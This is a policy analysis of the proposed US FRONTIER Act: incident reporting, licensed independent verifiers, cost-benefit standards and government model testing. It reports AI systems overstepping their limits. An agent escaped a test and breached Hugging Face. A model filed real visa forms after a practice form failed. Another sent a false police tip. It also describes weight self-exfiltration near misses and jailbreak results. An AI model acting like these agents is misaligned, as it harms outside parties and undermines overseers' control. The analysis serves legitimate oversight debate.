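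Models that a company keeps for itself never trigger a release report, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to others. Instead, a large developer would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule they agree on. Three months is a long time if a company is using an unreleased model to write most of its code. But the government would at least learn from the summary that such a model exists, which it might otherwise not discover until launch.

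Large developers would also have to register every year and pay a fee. A private company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a public company would have to name only majority owners. The difference probably reflects securities law, which already requires large shareholders in public companies to identify themselves. Operating a frontier model without a current registration would carry a penalty of $10,000 a day.

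### Incident reports

A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. It wouldn't have to finish its investigation first, and it could amend the report later. The first report would need only the date, some information about the event, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the Under Secretary requires by regulation. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

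Reportable events include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and the kind of deception described above when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. They also include unauthorized access to model weights and the theft or alteration of those weights. Read literally, the definition covers an employee who opens a file of weights without permission, so the government might receive many reports of minor security lapses.

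The fourth kind, "loss of control" of a model, is much harder to define. It could mean only that the developer can no longer stop the model, or it could include any significant action that nobody told the model to take and that its operator had tried to prevent. The bill doesn't define the term, nor does it include a definition among the regulations that the Under Secretary may write, which cover subjects such as reporting formats and redactions. Courts might have to settle the meaning in a penalty case, years after the first disputed incident.

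Congress could borrow a definition of "control incidents" that federal agencies have already written. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October. The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause, because somebody else was directing the agent. The guidance also calls on developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before the system runs again.

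The White House's public demands go further. Its task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process. A company that ignored the demand would face political trouble but wouldn't owe the daily penalties the FRONTIER Act would impose.

Those penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A developer that hid an incident for 60 days could owe $60 million. In California, it might owe $1 million if a court treated the concealment as one violation. A long violation would cost far more under the federal bill than under the state laws, but several short ones might cost less. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the same daily structure in the June draft might be weaker than the state penalties,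 partly because New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The fine would matter less to the biggest companies. A developer in the top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $9 million a day, so the maximum fine would add roughly 11% to its daily AI spending. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, the same fine would exceed its entire AI spending for the day. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which may deter a very rich company more than the fine.

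State attorneys general who opt in would receive the incident reports and could sue over violations, although a federal lawsuit would put theirs on hold. This lets a state act if the federal government loses interest, but it also makes it riskier for developers to be candid. Hoefer points out that a frank report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a prosecutor or plaintiff would want. The FRONTIER Act lets only officials who need to know see the reports, but it gives developers no immunity for what they disclose. It exempts independent verifiers' reports from public records requests, but not incident reports. Existing exemptions for confidential business information would protect much of the content, though a company's lawyers may not want to rely on them.

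Aviation regulators often protect people from punishment for honest mistakes they report, but punish concealment. A similar rule would suit AI incidents. It could bar the government from using a timely report as evidence in a penalty case, while still allowing it to investigate the underlying facts.

### What the rules would have caught in 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began in an internal test that prompted an unreleased model to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast. The state laws would not have required a report, because their definitions cover a hack that injures nobody only if it causes a catastrophe or involves a certain kind of deception.

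The FRONTIER Act probably would have required a report. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company is out of control even on a fairly narrow reading. The exemption for evaluations would not have applied, because it covers only deception. OpenAI would have had to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that the agent had escaped.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have required a company to report the breach. It gives companies 15 days to report an incident to the Homeland Security Department, but only if the incident occurs outside structured testing and involves a system that the company offers to others. This breach meets neither condition, at least if investigators treat everything the agent did as part of the test. A company could argue that an attack on a stranger's computers stops being a test once it leaves the laboratory,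 but the sponsors would do better to say so in the bill.

Reporting also comes after a model has escaped. After the Hugging Face breach, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam (D-Va.), a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language to the bill on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October are much harder to classify under the definition. In the first, the company told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

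No state law covers an event like this, because nobody was harmed. The FRONTIER Act might cover it, depending on what "loss of control" means. On the narrow reading there was no incident, because Anthropic could presumably have shut the model down at any time. On the broader reading in the federal guidance there probably was one, because the model left the practice environment and acted on a live government system. Hoefer thinks it closely resembles a control incident. The broader reading seems better for a reporting rule. Twenty stray visa forms do little damage, but a model that works around a broken test page by finding the real one could do the same with a payment system.

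In the second case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip.

Most of that delay would have been legal under every law in the table. The 72 hours start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't look at its logs for two months breaks no deadline. Even the last step, from late September to early October, might have met California's 15-day deadline, though it might have been too slow for a 72-hour one. These deadlines apply only if the tip counted as an incident, which raises the same question about loss of control as the visa forms.

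Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act addresses the problem by covering incidents that a developer should have known about, so a company could be at fault for failing to notice one. The effect would depend on how closely regulators expect companies to watch their models. If they expect someone to review every message that an agent sends to the police, the Philadelphia tip would have come to light within days, but if occasional sampling is enough, taking from July to September to notice it might pass as reasonable.

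The revision would also extend reporting to near misses. The October guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. For example, a model might try to copy its own weights to an outside server and fail because a firewall blocks it. From many such reports, the government might find that the same control keeps nearly failing at several companies, a pattern no single company could see.

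A laboratory that runs thousands of agents a day may have many minor near misses, and officials who receive reports of all of them will struggle to find the important ones. Immediate reports for serious cases and monthly summaries for minor ones would be more manageable.

Neither the introduced bill nor any of these deadlines would guarantee that the public or the victim learned of an incident. A press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, quotes Rep. Erin Houchin calling that week's escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." But the bill she co-sponsored would make incident reports confidential. From 2028, Congress and the president would get a yearly report with anonymized totals. OpenAI could have reported the breach on time without telling Hugging Face, and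 Anthropic would not have had to notify the Philadelphia police unless the tip posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A duty to notify anyone whose systems a model has entered would fix this, and companies already have similar duties after ordinary data breaches.

### Companies that grade their own plans

Critics object that under a disclosure regime the developer writes the plan, chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed. Punishing broken promises can also discourage companies from making strict ones. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives significant help with a bioweapon, and another promises only to "consider appropriate mitigations". If both release the same dangerous model, only the first has broken the law.

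The state laws provide only limited outside checks on developers. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit requirement. Illinois also requires an audit, which can show that a company ignored its plan but not that the plan is weak.

Supporters reply that publication still changes behavior. Once plans are public, researchers, journalists and rival companies can compare them, and a company with an obviously weaker plan has to explain why. Employees and courts can also hold a company to a written plan. The FRONTIER Act goes further by letting the Under Secretary set minimum contents for plans, and it would require licensed verifiers to judge whether the plans of very large developers are adequate. The objection therefore applies mainly to large developers below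 the top tier, whose auditors would not make that judgment.

The effect of the minimum contents will depend on how specific they are. Requiring "a threshold for biological risk" would change little, but requiring a particular test, with a score above which the developer must add safeguards, would answer most of the objection. Regulations that specific would be very difficult to write in 180 days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, warns that comparable transparency reports and outside audits rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The first regulations will therefore probably do little more than list the topics developers must cover, so the bill's requirement to review them every year matters more than the original deadline.

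Employees are another check on a company that assesses its own compliance, since they are often the only people who know that it has departed from its plan. California and Illinois protect them. In Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly on the investigation.

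The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections. The June draft included them, and *Congress moves at tech pace* calls them the draft's best-thought-out provision, but the sponsors left them out of the July bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no avenue to report a violation, which slightly overstates the problem because the bill lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident. An engineer could use that channel to report stolen weights. But it isn't designed for reporting that the company skipped a test its framework requires, and the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing the engineer in either case.

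Congress could fill the gap by passing a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Obernolte introduced and Lieu co-sponsors. It has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast. Restoring the June language to the FRONTIER Act would be simpler and would put very little burden on companies that follow their own plans.

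## Independent verification of a developer's safety measures

A compliance audit cannot show that a safety plan is weak. The FRONTIER Act would therefore have a second outside body, called an independent verification organization (IVO), judge whether the plans of the very largest developers are good enough.

Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that answers at least 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. An auditor looks up the model's score and checks whether the company added the safeguards if they were required. The auditor would accept a model that scored 78% without them, even if the test was careless. An IVO has to judge whether 80% is too high, whether the questions resemble the real work of making a weapon, and whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best answers. King compares the auditor's job to glancing at a student's essay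 to see that it answers the question, and the IVO's job to judging whether the argument is sound.

The two jobs overlap somewhat, since the IVO must also decide whether the company followed its framework.

### Getting a license

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, but applicants would supply much of the technical content. Each would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep its methods up to date, and how it would prescribe fixes and check that a company had made them. Two applicants could propose quite different tests for the same danger and both receive a license.

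The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the legal standard. Taken literally, the second finding would be very hard to make while testing methods are so immature, so officials would probably have to read "adequate" loosely to license anyone.

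Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that the market for IVOs will take years to set up, and the bill's deadlines support that. Companies already in the top tier would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first license goes to an IVO with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first such license then took six months, companies would have until about the end of February 2029 to hire an IVO, and its first report could come six months after that. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first license, so if no applicant qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

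### Reports, replies and referrals

Once hired, an IVO would have the right to timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The company could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An ordinary auditor would get worse access, since a company can forbid an auditor to take notes. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on what it could see. The IVO's work would cover models the company uses only internally, as well as those it releases.

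The text before the U.S. Congress sets a deadline for each step:

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment report | IVO, to the company and the Under Secretary simultaneously | At least every six months |
| Answer to the recommended fixes | Company, to the IVO | 14 days after receiving the report |
| Opinion on whether that answer is adequate | IVO, to the company | 7 days after receiving the answer |
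| Follow-up report, with the IVO's opinion | Company, to the Under Secretary | 30 days after receiving the assessment report |
| Public summary and redacted report | Company | 30 days after receiving the assessment report |
| Supplemental report, if an earlier conclusion no longer holds | IVO, to the company and the Under Secretary simultaneously | 7 days after the IVO decides this |
| Referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | IVO, to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after the IVO decides this |

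Sending the report to the government and the company at the same time makes it harder for the company to hide unfavorable findings. The IVO could choose to report more often than every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether someone else reproduces the findings.

Supplemental reports cover changes that occur between regular reports. Suppose an IVO approves a company's safeguards in March, and in May users discover that a new software tool lets the model get around them. Once the IVO concluded that its March finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report this. The company would have seven days to answer, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion. The company would have to send both to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report.

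The 72-hour referral is a request that the Secretary consider an emergency order restricting the model. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this is the only mandatory route to such an order, and that it covers only the top-tier companies. Nobody would be required to escalate an equally dangerous model from a smaller developer.

Section 5 requires the company to respond to the IVO's recommendations but does not directly require it to carry them out. A company could receive a damning report in January, reply that it disagreed, and receive another in July without paying a fine, provided it met every deadline. The Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory, which might fix this, but the bill does not list breaking those regulations as a punishable violation.

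Even supporters of the bill see this problem. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, has argued that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A published warning would put some pressure on the company and could help victims who later sued it. But a company racing to release a model might accept both risks. Congress could set a deadline for fixing serious deficiencies and fine companies that missed it. Companies would have a right to appeal to the Under Secretary.

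### How an IVO could lose its license

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if the IVO's plan proved materially misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, or if the IVO lost its independence. Obsolete methods would also be grounds for revocation, which matters because a difficult test in this field can become useless within a year.

An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified failed to meet the legal standard. Its defense would be that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This encourages IVOs to report problems, but also to list every conceivable weakness. A report with 200 recommendations protects the IVO well but gives the company little idea of what to fix first.

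### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO would judge a company against what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The definition requires enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill doesn't prescribe a formula, but the natural way to apply it is to compare expected values:

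B > p × H

Here B is the anticipated benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe, and H is the harm it would do.

A model passes only if its anticipated benefits outweigh its expected harm. Suppose a model has $10 billion in anticipated benefits and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion, and the model fails because its benefits only equal the harm.

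The verdict therefore depends on whether the probability is 0.1% or 1%, and nobody can measure it that precisely. Ruling out a 1% chance of disaster with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent trials without a disaster, and a company releases a given model only once. An IVO would instead have to combine estimates of factors such as how many people want to carry out an attack, how often the safeguards would fail, and how much the model's help would improve an attacker's chances. Honest experts could easily underestimate each of those three by a factor of 2.2. The combined probability would then be too low by a factor of more than ten, which is enough to pass a model that should fail.

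The benefits are uncertain too, and the bill does not specify a baseline for measuring them. If an existing model already provides $9 billion of the $10 billion in benefits, the new one adds only $1 billion. If only that $1 billion counts, the new model would merely break even at a 0.1% risk. A company would prefer to count the whole $10 billion.

The standard also permits more danger from more valuable models. A model with $100 billion in anticipated benefits could pass despite a 9% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. That would probably appall most people, especially if those who bore the risk got little of the benefit.

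Comparing totals can also let a developer omit a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a $1 million filter would halve the 0.1% risk in the first example. It would prevent $500 million in expected harm, so it would be well worth adding. Yet the model passes without it, and under the bill the IVO would recommend only the fixes needed to reach the acceptable level. A better standard would also require any safeguard whose expected benefit clearly exceeded its cost.

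Some weighing of benefits is hard to avoid, because nobody can prove that a frontier model poses no catastrophic risk, and a rule that allowed none would ban every such model. But a model should not pass just because its assessor assumed a low probability of catastrophe when the true probability is unknown. The Under Secretary, who sets the minimum requirements for assessments, could make each IVO publish a range for the probability and apply the test to the highest figure in it. A range of 0.1% to 1% would then fail in the first example, and the company would have to add safeguards or find better evidence. This would sometimes hold back a safe model, but that seems reasonable when the possible harm is so large.

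Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis and the decision to release a high-risk model to companies with a strong incentive to release. The objection is largely right. The IVO would challenge a very large developer's reasoning, but the developer would not need the IVO's approval to release a model and could release a new one between reports. Developers below the top tier would not have to submit their analysis to any outside review.

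### The case for competing verifiers

King traces the idea of licensed private regulators to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the goals, and private regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet them.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a version of this. As introduced, the bill had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and it gave developers of certified systems a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification was voluntary. The FRONTIER Act also uses private bodies, but it makes verification compulsory for the biggest companies and gives the legal protection to the verifiers instead of the developers.

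The main argument for this arrangement is speed. A test written into a statute in 2026 could be useless by 2028, and Congress is slow to amend laws. An IVO could replace the test as soon as its staff noticed the problem, as long as its licensed plan allowed the change. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says no law can keep up with the technology, and he wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. King expects the market to attract former AI engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government AI institutes. He also thinks verifiers would compete on reputation, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one.

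Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment makes a more modest argument in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. He thinks outside evaluation would quickly add to what the executive branch can do on its own and give insight into how laboratories use their models internally. That argument holds even if competition between verifiers is weak, as long as the verifiers are competent and honest.

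### Who chooses and pays the judge

Each developer would hire an IVO of its choice, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. The top tier has only about five companies, so an IVO might have just two clients and would lose half its verification income if one left. Developers would avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, as King rightly argues, but they might avoid strict ones for the same commercial reasons.

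Reputation would correct this only if bad work came to light. Suppose a careless IVO leaves a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe and a careful one leaves 0.5%. The careless IVO has about a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster for five years (0.98^5), compared with about 98% for the careful one, so their records would probably look identical. The government would have to compare their methods to tell them apart, and revoking a license after a disaster would come too late to help much.

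The bill has some protections against leniency. IVOs would have to disclose their funding and audit their own independence, and the Government Accountability Office, which does investigations for Congress, would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry. But the bill explicitly bans making an outside auditor's fee depend on its findings only in the section on ordinary audits, and section 5 has no equivalent. The Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules could, and probably would, add one.

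Trahan's November revision would address companies' choice of evaluator more directly by having the government assign evaluators and by guaranteeing them access. An IVO would then gain much less from leniency, since a company could not reward it with repeat business. Assignment would weaken competition for clients, but that competition is partly what causes the leniency. The government could keep the useful part of competition by giving more assignments to the IVOs that found the most serious faults. Paying IVOs from a common fund, financed by a levy on all very large developers, would be safer than charging a fee to the company under review.

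IVOs would also need the revision to define precise audit duties for recursive self-improvement, because a model that helps write its successor's code may be changing the system they are assessing.

A September paper that Bogen co-wrote at CDT warns about capture, in which the overseer ends up serving the industry, and about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. The worry about capture is well founded here. The moat is a smaller problem in the FRONTIER Act, because only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would need an IVO. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar arrangements. Their support makes companies more likely to cooperate, but it is also a reason to check who writes the conflict-of-interest rules.

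### Immunity from lawsuits

An IVO that was licensed when it assessed a model would be immune from claims arising from a catastrophe the model caused, except claims for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. Nobody could sue it for property damage alone, however careless it had been.

Even the exception would be hard to use. Victims would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The IVO could also ask the judge to dismiss the case before it had to hand over any documents, so victims would have to describe deliberate wrongdoing in some detail before they could see the emails that might prove it. An IVO that had acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

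A firm that earns $20 million a year from verification could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and an insurer might refuse to cover the firm. Without a limit on liability, careful people might stay out of the business. But Congress could make the protection much less generous by allowing claims for gross negligence up to a cap and requiring IVOs to carry insurance for that amount. Insurers would then have their own reason to check the IVOs' work.

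As written, the immunity fits badly with Fathom's hope that verifiers will be accountable for real-world outcomes. A verifier's main penalty for bad work would be losing its license. Section 5 forbids an IVO from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its civil fines apply only to developers. The general federal law against false statements to the government might still apply to an IVO that lied in a report.

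### Finding enough qualified people

Few organizations can judge whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate, and the independence rule would reduce that number further. Many of the people who best understand these models work for the companies that make them, or did until recently. The rule will have to allow former employees to serve as assessors but bar them from assessing companies whose shares they still own.

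Private firms may be unable to do some of the most sensitive work. Rep. Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.), who wants mandatory government testing, says outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, such as a biosecurity laboratory, while remaining responsible for the result. Subcontracting would help IVOs obtain rare expertise, but it would not give anyone access to classified information about weapons.

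The government would also need experts to judge the applicants' plans. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill appropriates no money for the Under Secretary's office. An understaffed office would probably either license very few IVOs or approve weak ones.

It would also have to decide how suspicious an IVO should be. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited review of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The FRONTIER Act calls for ongoing assessment with unredacted records, which is well above the lowest level, but it doesn't specify how hard an IVO must look for things a company has hidden. AVERI supports the bill and wants its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing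 provisions, and this question would be a good place to start.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators can make only limited use of a developer's records and systems unless employees can explain them. A dispute at OpenAI shows how risky it can be for employees to talk to evaluators.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was the company's main technical contact for the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

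The researchers gave their account on 8 October in posts and an open letter. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

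OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to embedding them. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the statement at length.

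The public evidence cannot settle whether OpenAI or the researchers it fired are right. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but they had not seen OpenAI's evidence. The company may have had a good reason that it kept private. Even so, an engineer at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that talking frankly to an evaluator is dangerous, particularly if the limits on what they may say are unclear.

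The FRONTIER Act would help somewhat. METR was there because OpenAI had invited it, whereas an IVO would have a legal right to speak to staff, and a company that blocked it could face fines of up to $1 million a day. But because the bill has no whistleblower protections, the company could still fire employees for what they told the IVO. Having the government assign evaluators wouldn't help with that either.

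Congress could protect anyone who gives information to an IVO in good faith, whether or not the IVO asked for it, because an engineer may know about a failed test that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. The protection should override company confidentiality policies for anything relevant to the assessment, but a company should still be able to punish an employee who sends the same material to a competitor. The IVO would already have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the company would lose little by letting its staff speak freely to the IVO.

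## Government testing of models in the United States

The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers are still a proposal, but federal employees already test frontier models, including some unreleased ones. This testing depends on developers' goodwill because no federal law requires a company to hand over a model before release, wait for the results or act on them.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has announced security testing agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

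According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after their public release, and developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn much more from these versions than from the ordinary product. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the refusal shows only that the safeguards blocked that question. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so the government also needs to know what the model would answer without them.

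Specialists from other parts of government can take part in testing through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. A virologist or weapons scientist can judge answers that are outside the expertise of a computer scientist at Commerce. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

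The findings are meant to help developers improve their products and to keep the government informed. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, but it has published only a handful.

CAISI does this work on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. At that rate, it would have had about $17.5 million for the 21 months between the first agreements and the May announcement. Even if it had spent all of that on 40 evaluations, each would have cost about $440,000, including salaries and computing.

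The office has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out in April after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. This fall the office was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

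### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI's most detailed public reports cover Chinese models because the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of them. It can test models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, without an agreement because DeepSeek lets anyone download their weights.

The first report came out in September 2025 and compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the security results, which were worse for DeepSeek than the capability results. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the findings in terms a testing body would not normally want, saying the report made clear that "American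 AI dominates".

The second report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), came out on 1 May. CAISI ran the model on cloud-based chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, chosen in advance so that the results could not influence the selection. For tasks that required tools, CAISI gave every model the same agent software and computing budget.

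| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Scientific reasoning | 74% | 72% | 79% |
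| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Contest mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall rating | | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

A plain average would count an easy question as much as a hard one. CAISI instead calculated the overall rating with item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance p that a model solves a task is then:

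p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converted ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. The table helps explain the disagreement. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests, but trails it by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions, so a developer would find it hard to train a model on either test. V4's lower scores on these two tests support CAISI's view that DeepSeek's choice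 of benchmarks made V4 look better than it is. The mathematics contests could not have shown a large gap, because every model in the table scored above 90% on them.

The eight-month figure is still less reliable than it looks. Each field counts equally, and V4's results in hacking and abstract reasoning come from one benchmark each, so two benchmarks determine about 40% of its rating. CAISI gave V4 only some of the hacking tasks and estimated the rest of the score.

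The equal budgets suit a comparison between countries but are less suitable for judging danger, because a determined attacker can spend more and use better tools. None of the nine benchmarks measured whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons. The report therefore shows that CAISI can do careful, transparent work, but not how well it tests for the catastrophic risks in the federal bills.

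In 2026 CAISI published a result that favored a Chinese model over an American one, which is reassuring about its independence. It found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

### The June 2026 executive order

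The White House argued through the spring over how long the government should have to review a model before release. It postponed the signing of an executive order on 21 May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

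Trump signed the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge and gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

One was to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The other was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The government and the company choose those partners together. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure, for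 example, find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

The order also set a 30-day deadline for defensive work, including a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate fixes for software flaws. It expressly does not require a license or approval to release a model.

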